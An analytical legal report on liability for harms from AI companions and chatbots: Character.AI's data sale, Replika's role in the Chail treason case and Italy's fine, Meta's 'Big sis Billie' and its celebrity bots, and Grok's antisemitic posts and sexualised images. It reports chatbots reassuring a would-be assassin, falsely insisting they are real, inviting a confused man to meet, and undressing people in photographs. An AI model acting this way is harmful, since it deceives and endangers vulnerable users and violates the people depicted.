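On 14 November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million for the app from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. It asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge allowed the bid to open the auction on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Anyone with a complaint about the characters under their new owner will need to know who the backer is.

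By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats users had written as minors. They also argued that a buyer could not take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. According to Hong, the data for sale included internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

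Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that the app stop using its characters without permission, won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. The combined cash of $44.7 million is less than the company's reported debt, even before bankruptcy costs.

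The states appear to have won their most important point. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or data associated with them, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). But the states had also objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who joined at 16 in 2023 is now an adult, and the announced exclusion doesn't clearly cover that person's old conversations. It may also miss children who registered as adults. The buyer says it will maintain high safety and privacy standards, but that promise would be easier to enforce if the court wrote it into the sale order. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

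## Replika: a user's crime and a regulator's fine

Megan Garcia blamed a companion app for the death of one of its users. Replika, another companion app, came up in an English court case after a user set out to kill someone else. The user was the only defendant. In Italy, a regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million without showing that any conversation had injured anyone.

Luka, a San Francisco company, makes Replika. Users create a companion and choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka has said that it designs its own AI models, so it can't easily blame a separate model developer.

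### The companion in the Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in a private part of Windsor Castle's grounds. He wore a metal mask, carried a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to having an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill. Lee, Durbin and colleagues reported for the BBC that his was the first treason conviction in more than 40 years.

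*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) summarises Chail's exchanges with a Replika companion called Sarai. Chail joined the app on 2 December and told Sarai three days later that he was an assassin. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train to Windsor the same day.

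But when Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but it also agreed that the two of them would be united in death. Chail told police that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered the line about living and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that account, so the chatbot appears in the case as both an encouragement and a reason he stopped.

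Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about how ill Chail had been. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, agreed that its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions, but thought Chail could still tell that he was talking to software. On 18 December, Chail had asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming. The judge found that by Christmas Day he was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

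Hilliard nevertheless held that Chail's responsibility was significant, because Chail had conceived the plan early in 2021, when he was not psychotic. He had applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He was searching online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he met Sarai.

The judge sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five years on licence. Chail would stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed, then move to prison. The judge shortened each term because of Chail's mental disorder but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which he considered only as part of the evidence about Chail's state of mind.

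Hilliard's task was to sentence Chail, so he had no reason to consider whether Luka shared the blame. To convict someone at Luka of helping Chail, prosecutors would have had to show that the person knew what Chail intended. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, and nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that a Luka employee had read the chats.

### What a claim against Luka would have had to prove

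A civil claim wouldn't have required proof that anyone at Luka knew of the plan, but it would have been difficult for other reasons. Chail physically injured nobody. If he had wounded a guard who then sued Luka for negligence, the guard would have had to show that a more careful design would have prevented the injury. English courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, so they might not have accepted that Luka owed the guard a duty of care.

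The chronology is a serious problem for causation. Chail made his plan months before he downloaded the app and already owned the crossbow, so Luka could not have caused the plan or the purchase. The guard has a better argument that Chail might have given up in December if Sarai had responded differently. Chail told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor, which is some evidence for this. The reply of 22 December is the closest link between a particular message and something Chail then did, though it may have affected only the timing.

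Luka would argue that Sarai's other replies saved lives, because Chail stopped when he remembered one of them. A court would then have to guess what he would have done with a more cautious companion or no companion.

Foreseeability looks easier to prove. Luka told the Italian regulator in May 2023 that it had developed filters for language associated with self-harm, insults or murder, which made the model change the subject or offer self-help resources. A company that builds such filters has foreseen that users may talk about murder. But Luka's statement came 17 months after Chail's arrest, and the guard would need company records to show which filters were running in December 2021. Luka could also argue that many users pretend to be assassins, and that Chail, who called himself a Sith after the villains of *Star Wars*, seemed to be doing the same. That defence gets weaker from 17 December,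 when he named a real person as his target.

The guard would also have to say what a better reply looked like. In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companions should not support users unconditionally. They propose that a companion should respond to bad conduct by becoming more distant, refusing to help or discouraging the user, and should be firmer when the wrong is clearer or more serious. Reassuring a man about bringing forward an assassination falls far short of that standard. But the proposal would not show what a reasonable company did in 2021, because it dates from nearly four years after the event, and Lange and colleagues say they are discussing users' accountability, not developers' accountability or legal liability.

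Chail himself would have had an even weaker claim, because English courts usually refuse to compensate people for the consequences of their own crimes. The families in the wrongful-death suits against Character.AI did not face that obstacle.

### The Italian block and the fine

Italy's data protection authority began investigating Replika on its own initiative after reading press reports. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In June the authority suspended the order on several conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, and add a "cooling-off period" to stop children who had been turned away from entering another date of birth. It also had to plan ways for users to report inappropriate replies.

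The authority opened formal proceedings in February 2024 over the state of the service on the day of the original order. Luka did not respond or ask for a hearing. The resulting decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found that Luka had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in three areas: legal basis, transparency and age checks. The authority announced the €5 million fine in a May 2025 press release, Garante privacy's *AI*.

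Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only on one of six legal bases, such as consent or the need to perform a contract, and it must identify the basis before it starts. Luka used people's chats both to produce replies and to improve its model. Its privacy policy mentioned some bases in general terms without connecting them to particular uses, and it gave none for developing the model. Luka later supplied an assessment that separated the two uses, but the document was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had done this work before February 2023. The authority left the question of whether the bases Luka eventually named were valid to a separate investigation into the model.

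The regulator's transparency findings were more routine. The privacy policy was available only in English, did not state how long Luka kept data, and was misleading about transfers to the United States. It barred children under 13 but did not make clear that Replika was for adults only.

The authority linked its strongest warnings about risk to the missing age checks. Luka said its mobile app already had an age gate, but the authority found that registration required only a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users who said they were children, and it could send them sexually explicit replies. Because Luka said Replika was only for adults, it did not need children's data to provide the service, so collecting any broke the GDPR's rule on data minimisation. But the authority found no breach of the rules on children's consent, because the adults-only policy meant Luka was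 not offering the service to children.

By April 2025 Luka had corrected the legal-basis problem by rewriting its privacy policy, but its age checks were still poor. A child could register with a false date of birth, then change it to the real one and keep the account. Someone who failed the age check could also get in by browsing in incognito mode and giving a different email address. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining problems with the policy. The published decision omits the passages on the fine, so it is unclear how much of the €5 million relates to each infringement.

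Luka has appealed, and no court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. Luka could win the way OpenAI did. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI. OpenAI had acquired a recognised base in Ireland while the Italian proceedings were under way, and the court held that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to its Irish counterpart. The court did not rule on OpenAI's objections to the findings on legal basis and age checks, so the judgment does not settle whether similar findings against Luka were right.

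Luka had told the authority that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. But it did not name the Dutch company, give an address or supply any documents, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The OpenAI judgment will probably not help Luka unless Luka produces much better evidence, because the Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's establishment.

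The same authority fined Character.AI's operator €158,000 in July 2026, partly over age checks and its privacy notice, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### A breach without an injury

The imaginary guard would have to show a link between Sarai's words and his wound. The Italian authority did not have to link a chatbot's words to any harm, because a company can break the GDPR before its chatbot has said anything harmful. Luka broke the legal-basis rule by using people's chats without first identifying a legal ground for each use. It broke the age-check rule simply by failing to take proper precautions against a risk to children.

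The burden of proof also favoured the authority. The GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it complies, so the undated assessment was of little use to Luka. In a negligence claim, the injured person would normally have to find the documents and prove what was missing from them. The authority cited foreign press reports of self-harm associated with Replika to support its view that the infringements were serious, but it did not find that a conversation had caused any particular injury.

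This makes data protection law a quick but limited way to act against an operator. The fine does not compensate any user. Luka could fix the legal-basis infringement by rewriting a policy, without changing what its companions say. Better age checks would do more to protect children, but they would not have kept out Chail, who was an adult.

### What companion users say

Neither case shows much about what ordinary users expect from the companies that run their companions. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults in November 2025, recruited from Reddit communities about AI companionship. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on services including Replika, Nomi.AI, Character.AI and ChatGPT.

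Some participants described sexual or violent messages they had not asked for. One had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. Another deleted a Nomi.AI companion after failing for two or three weeks to stop its sexual behaviour. Others worried about dependence and constant flattery. Several had been distressed when a company changed or withdrew a model, and one said it felt as if a companion was "being ripped out of my arms".

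Participants mostly held the companies responsible, and some complained that the companies blamed users instead. One said a Replika moderator had replied to a complaint with a "wall of legalese" and suggested the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. Another accused a lead developer of telling people that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. A third said a refused request often went through after four or five attempts, and inferred that developers must know how weak their restrictions are. A lawyer trying to prove foreseeability would want to test that inference against the company's logs.

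Eom and colleagues conclude that responsibility "runs inversely to control", meaning that companies control the service while users have to cope when it changes or goes wrong. The interviews support this as a description of how committed users feel. They are weaker evidence of how companies behave, because the researchers did not independently check what participants told them and only a few participants described trying to report harm. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample leaves out most people who quit after a bad experience.

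The participants disagreed about safeguards. One supported age limits because children may not recognise when a conversation has become inappropriate. Another also supported them but objected to OpenAI's plan to have an outside company attach names and birth dates to accounts. A participant who worked with teenagers expected them to get round any age check, which fits what the Italian authority found when it tested Replika's age checks.

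Participants were just as divided over filters. One wanted companies to intervene over suicide or paedophilia, but not to "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another felt punished when ChatGPT's tone changed after a message about feelings, while a third preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers because they didn't change the rest of the conversation. These reactions complicate Lange and colleagues' suggestion that a companion should become more neutral when a user shows signs of unhealthy attachment. They recognise that a sudden change can be jarring and recommend a gradual shift or a short explanation. A fixed disclaimer would be less upsetting, but it would not have stopped Sarai from reassuring Chail.

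## Meta's AI characters: "Big sis Billie" and the celebrity imitations

Meta trained the model behind "Big sis Billie", invented the character and owned Facebook Messenger, where Billie chatted with anyone who wrote to it. Replika's users design their own companions, so Luka can at least argue that the users chose the personality, but Meta could not argue this about Billie. When a man died after setting out to meet Billie, Meta was the only company his family could blame.

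### The invitation to New York

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025, when he was 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. In the Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed what happened next from interviews with the family and a transcript of the chats.

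The transcript is only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue began by typing the letter "T", apparently by accident, and Billie flirted with him from then on. He called it his sister, told it in garbled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused, and never asked for romantic role-play. Billie said its love for him was more than sisterly and offered to come to New Jersey, but he suggested visiting it instead. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL", and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

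On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. That evening he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was artificial, but not very effectively. A line at the top of the chat said that AI generates the messages and that some may be inaccurate, but Billie's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, and a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside its picture. In *Walters*, OpenAI benefited because the reader knew that ChatGPT makes things up. Wongbandue was much more vulnerable, and when he asked the question that the disclaimer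 should have settled, he got a false answer.

Meta had launched the original Billie in autumn 2023 with Kendall Jenner, the model and reality television star, using an AI-generated likeness of her as its face. Billie was one of 28 characters, many of them tied to celebrities. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a version of Billie on Messenger, with the same opening line and a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman. The company told Reuters that Big sis Billie is not Jenner and does not purport to be her.

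As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Wongbandue's death. Horwitz's account mentions no lawsuit, and Meta declined to comment on the death. The family may still have time to sue, because New Jersey generally allows two years for a wrongful-death claim.

They would have an easier case in one respect than the imaginary guard at Windsor, because Chail had made his plan before he met Sarai, whereas Wongbandue seems to have had no reason to go to New York that night except Billie. But Meta would reply that a fall in the dark is an ordinary accident, and that Wongbandue suggested the visit. A court could decide that the fall was too remote from anything Billie wrote, even though he would have stayed at home without her messages.

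Plaintiffs in a design case usually need to name a safer design, and the family could at least propose a character trained never to claim to be real. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, told Reuters that he would probably not have gone if Billie hadn't made that claim. That training would not have spoiled the character for users who wanted a friendly older sister.

### What Meta's standards allowed

Reuters had also seen "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

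Meta's standards permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also allowed a chatbot to argue, if a user asked, that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could write a false article about a living British royal's health if it added that the claim was untrue. Because Meta had no rule requiring accuracy, a chatbot was also allowed to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals.

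Other rules were much stricter. Chatbots could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". They had to refuse requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift, and the document suggested answering one sexualised request with a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. The standards clearly anticipated in some detail what users would ask for.

But the document did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. That omission is more relevant to Wongbandue's death than any of the passages that caused the public outcry.

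After Reuters asked about the document in August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to provide the revised document. Four months after Wongbandue died, Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, including one at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

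### What a written rule proves

A document like this can supply evidence that earlier plaintiffs lacked. Walters had no proof of carelessness at OpenAI, and Garcia had to infer what Google knew from its general research on chatbots. A parent suing Meta over a chatbot's romantic conversation with a child could use it to show that several departments had considered that kind of conversation and approved it. This would help prove that the harm was foreseeable, and could also support punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger.

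The standards would also weaken a defence under Section 230, because Meta would struggle to call a reply somebody else's content after telling its own contractors which replies to accept. Speaking to Reuters, the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek similarly distinguished letting a user post troubling material from producing it. She thought the moral difference was clear but said that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

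Stone's explanation that the passages were a mistake is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved them. It could still be true, because someone can approve a 200-page document without reading every example, but a jury would want to hear from the people who signed. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If they repeated this under oath, their testimony would suggest that Meta had chosen to accept more risk.

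The document would help the Wongbandue family less than it would help a parent. The family would be relying on a missing rule, and a company can leave a rule out without having considered the danger. They would also need to show that the rule was already missing in March 2025, because Reuters reported on the document five months later. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence with safety improvements made after an injury, such as Meta's deletions, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

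Companies could respond by putting less in writing, but contractors who rate thousands of replies need instructions, and a company that gave them none would have trouble showing that it had taken care.

### The celebrity imitations

Two weeks after the Billie story, Reuters reported that Meta's services were hosting dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others without permission. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool. But a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift, according to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

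The characters often insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited the test user to meet. Some produced realistic intimate pictures of the adults they imitated. Users had also created publicly available chatbots of child celebrities, and one of these chatbots generated a shirtless picture of a 16-year-old actor. Stone admitted that Meta's tools should not have made intimate pictures of the adults or any pictures of the child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's rules.

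These failures raise a different legal problem from the passages on children. Meta's written rules allowed the romantic role-play that people complained about, but they prohibited sexual pictures of celebrities, and Meta then released tools that produced them. The prohibition shows that Meta foresaw the harm, so a plaintiff would focus on how little the company did to prevent it.

Meta defended the characters themselves. Its rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity chatbots were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found several without the label. Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its story, and Stone would not comment on why.

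The employee was a product leader in Meta's generative AI division who had also made a chatbot imitating the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Stone said the employee had made her chatbots for product testing, but the figures they displayed showed more than 10 million interactions with users. Stone's explanation may have worsened Meta's legal position. Testing the company's products is part of a product leader's job, so Meta could be vicariously liable for her use of Swift's name on a chatbot.

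### Who could sue over each kind of character

A celebrity would most likely rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States, this right comes from state law and varies by state. California's statute covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. The claimant can recover the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus the defendant's profits from the use. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone believed the imitation, so a label saying "parody" or "AI" is not a complete defense.

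| Kind of character | Who could sue | Main grounds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Meta, such as Big sis Billie | A harmed user or the user's family | Negligence, product liability, consumer protection | Linking the character's words to the injury |
| Made by a Meta employee, such as the two Swift chatbots | The person imitated | Right of publicity | The parody defence |
| Licensed from a real person, such as the original Billie | The celebrity, or a harmed user | Breach of contract and right of publicity for the celebrity; the same grounds as for Billie for the user | What the licence allowed |
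| Made by a user | The person imitated, or a harmed user | Right of publicity; negligence or product liability | Finding the creator, and Section 230 |

California courts make an exception for work that transforms a likeness into something new. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that Meta's chatbots didn't seem to qualify because they simply used the stars' images. Meta could more easily defend a chatbot that made fun of Swift's songwriting than one that claimed to be Swift and invited a stranger to her home in Nashville.

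Meta could also argue that it gained nothing commercially from a free chatbot. That argument seems weak because Meta makes its money by selling advertisers its users' attention, but a court would find it hard to work out how much profit came from one character.

Licensed characters have caused trouble too. *Meta's AI Chatbots Using Celebrities' Voices Had Explicit Chats with Reporters* (Jackson, 2025) cites an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta's companions had described sexual fantasies involving minors in the voices of stars such as John Cena and Kristen Bell. Cena and Bell had licensed their voices to Meta. A performer who has licensed a voice can't complain that the company used it, only that the use went beyond the contract.

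The rock band No Doubt brought a claim of this kind over *Band Hero*, a video game it had licensed its members' likenesses to. Players could make the band's avatars perform other artists' songs, which the band said it had never agreed to. In 2011 a California appeal court let the claim continue and found that the avatars were not transformative, because they were realistic copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. Meta's licensed voices are a close parallel, except that nobody at the company scripted what they would say.

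Jenner would have a harder time suing over Big sis Billie, because Meta had removed her face and Billie was never her name. She could cite a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision that let the game show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. The court thought the robot could evoke White's identity without copying her face. But a dark-haired older sister is a much vaguer reference than White's wig and letter board, so only people who remembered the original promotion would be likely to think of Jenner.

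The user who made an imitation is the obvious first defendant, but may be anonymous and may have earned nothing from it. If the celebrity sued Meta instead, the company would invoke Section 230, arguing that the user supplied the name and picture. Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal rights. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, decided in 2021 that a television newsreader could bring a state right of publicity claim against Facebook over the use of her photograph. A celebrity might therefore do better to sue Meta in the Third Circuit than in California. In either court, she could also argue that Meta's own model generated the flirtatious messages and the images.

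As with Character.AI, a user harmed by one of these chatbots would have more reason to sue the company than the hobbyist. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried that an obsessive fan might come looking for the star who had apparently invited him. If such a fan attacked her, her claim would depend on negligence, because the right of publicity compensates her for the use of her identity and was not designed to protect her physical safety.

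### Warnings and information orders

Officials had started to complain before Reuters published anything. In May 2025 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, demanded that Meta halt its AI role-playing feature, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role Playing Feature* (2025). He objected in a letter that Meta did not warn parents and that adults could use the chatbots to simulate sexual encounters with children.

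Anyone harmed by sexual role-play after May could argue, as Starbuck could with his letters to Google, that Meta knew about the problem and left the feature running. The *Journal*'s report and Marshall's letter came too late to help the Wongbandue family prove what Meta knew in March.

The Reuters report on the standards led to a US Senate investigation and to a letter in which 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies not to sexualise children. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from users' engagement, test for harm to children and teenagers, and enforce age limits.

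The companies had to answer, but the orders did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The FTC issued them under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it can use what it learns in a later case. The question about approving characters is well chosen, because a truthful answer from Meta would have to explain who approved the standards and who allowed an employee's test chatbots to reach the public. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, so it is less likely to produce much about confused adults.

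### New Mexico's order

New Mexico obtained a court order that covers AI characters directly. According to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury first heard claims against Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and a judge then considered whether the company had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is, broadly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air.

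PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reported that in March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Both sums concern the effect of Facebook and Instagram on children more generally, so they provide little basis for predicting what a court would award for harm by an AI character alone.

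The judge's other orders, which matter more here, included restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. In an interview for *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, described these restrictions as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". Meta had said its policy prohibited such interactions all along, and the ban makes that a legal duty.

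Like the Italian authority in Replika's case, the state did not have to trace one child's injury to one conversation. But the order protects only children in New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline, and the company said it would appeal. Later that month Torrez was drafting a state law on AI chatbots, which suggests he did not want to depend on the order alone.

### Whether the 2026 settlement covers AI characters

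On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a separate case brought by a coalition of 51 attorneys general, and a federal judge in California entered the agreement as a judgment the same day. Meta will pay at most $17.2 billion over ten years and admits no liability, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The widely reported figure of $18 billion also includes a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains.

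The settlement does not appear to restrict what AI characters may say to children. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists time limits, a night-time block, age checks and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, but does not mention AI characters. Torrez told Fortune that he had hoped the national deal would include New Mexico's chatbot ban. The omission is not very surprising, since the states filed their complaint in October 2023, weeks after Meta launched its first celebrity characters.

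Some of the terms could still affect AI characters indirectly. Better age checks would help Meta keep teenagers away from characters meant for adults, and the agreement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. But messaging does not count towards the two-hour daily limit, and teenagers can still use messages during the night-time block. Big sis Billie was a Messenger contact, so unless the agreement treats chats with AI differently from other messages, a 14-year-old who has reached the daily limit on Instagram could keep talking to a character like Billie until morning.

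The states gave up claims arising from the conduct they had alleged, including claims they did not yet know about. Meta could argue that this includes claims about its AI characters, because the complaint accused it of using its technology to "ensnare" young people. The states would answer that their 2023 case was about addictive social media, not sexual conversations with a chatbot. The states' argument seems stronger, but the wording gives Meta's some support.

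They may also have protected themselves more directly. The settlement preserves claims from state investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, identified in a letter dated the day before. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so outsiders can't tell whether it names AI characters. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reported that Weiser said on the day of the settlement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

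Private individuals also keep their claims, so the settlement does not prevent the Wongbandue family from suing. Its safeguards would not have protected Wongbandue himself, because they are for users under 18.

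## Grok on X: one company as developer, operator and platform

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X. Any user can tag @grok in a post, and its answer appears underneath. Big sis Billie's messages went to one person at a time, so the public learned about them only when Reuters described a transcript. Grok's public answers can also harm people who have never used the chatbot.

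### How the roles came under one owner

When somebody tags the Grok account, the model receives the post, the surrounding conversation and its standing instructions, and the account publishes the reply without anyone checking it first. Users can ask for pictures in the same way. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, from December 2024 paying subscribers could tag Grok, ask it to edit an image and get the result in a public reply. X opened image generation to all its users a year later.

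xAI trains the model and writes the instructions. X was a separate company, also under Musk's control, until xAI bought it in March 2025. Musk then folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July.

This leaves X with no outside vendor to blame, whereas NEDA blamed Cass for Tessa's diet tips. Injured people also have a solvent company to pursue, unlike those with claims against Character.AI. But companies with a common owner are still separate legal persons. For example, X Internet Unlimited Company provides the social network in Britain, while xAI has provided the separate Grok app. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle counted three variants of Grok in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), and a regulator with power over one variant may not have power over another.

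### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the Grok account praised Adolf Hitler, insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. Four days later it apologised on X and gave a technical explanation.

xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. It blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a request, which had been active for 16 hours and had brought outdated instructions back into use. The company said it had tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In a thread full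 of hatred, xAI said, these lines led Grok to go along with the earlier posts when it should have refused.

The explanation is plausible, because instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour without retraining, but it rests on xAI's account of its own tests. It also can't be complete, since none of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The model must have learned the antisemitic material in training, and a few sentences about tone were enough to override whatever xAI had done to suppress it.

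xAI had both written those instructions and trained the model. If an outside customer had written them, the customer and the developer could have argued about which of them was at fault. As with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, users also contributed by posting hateful remarks in the thread, but xAI had told its model to imitate them.

Few people could have sued in the United States, where the law protects most hateful speech and an insult to a whole group usually doesn't count as defamation of its individual members. Someone Grok falsely accused by name could have brought a defamation claim like Starbuck's. The pictures Grok began to produce that winter were a more serious legal problem because most of them showed particular people.

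### Counting the sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok's account posted the results publicly, often underneath the photograph the target had shared.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December, when the feature launched, to 8 January, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported. The CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained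 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

If the sample was random, the figure of three million has a sampling error of about 1%. The figure for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone could mean the true number is between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more than sampling error. The Decoder described the analysis as AI-assisted, whereas a CCDH spokesperson said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the sample was representative and "manually reviewed". Both descriptions could be true if software sorted the images and people checked some or all of its work.

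The CCDH also acknowledged that it had not examined the original photographs or the users' prompts, or determined whether anyone consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million may therefore show adults who asked for the change, people who were already wearing a bikini, or people who do not exist. Vergnolle overstates the evidence when she writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The CCDH's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it counts sexualised pictures of people who look like children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

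The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the research group AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. It found that 2% of the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger, about four times the CCDH's share for children. The two shares measure different things, because AI Forensics counted 18-year-olds and did not limit its figure to sexualised images. It also used a Google AI model to judge age.

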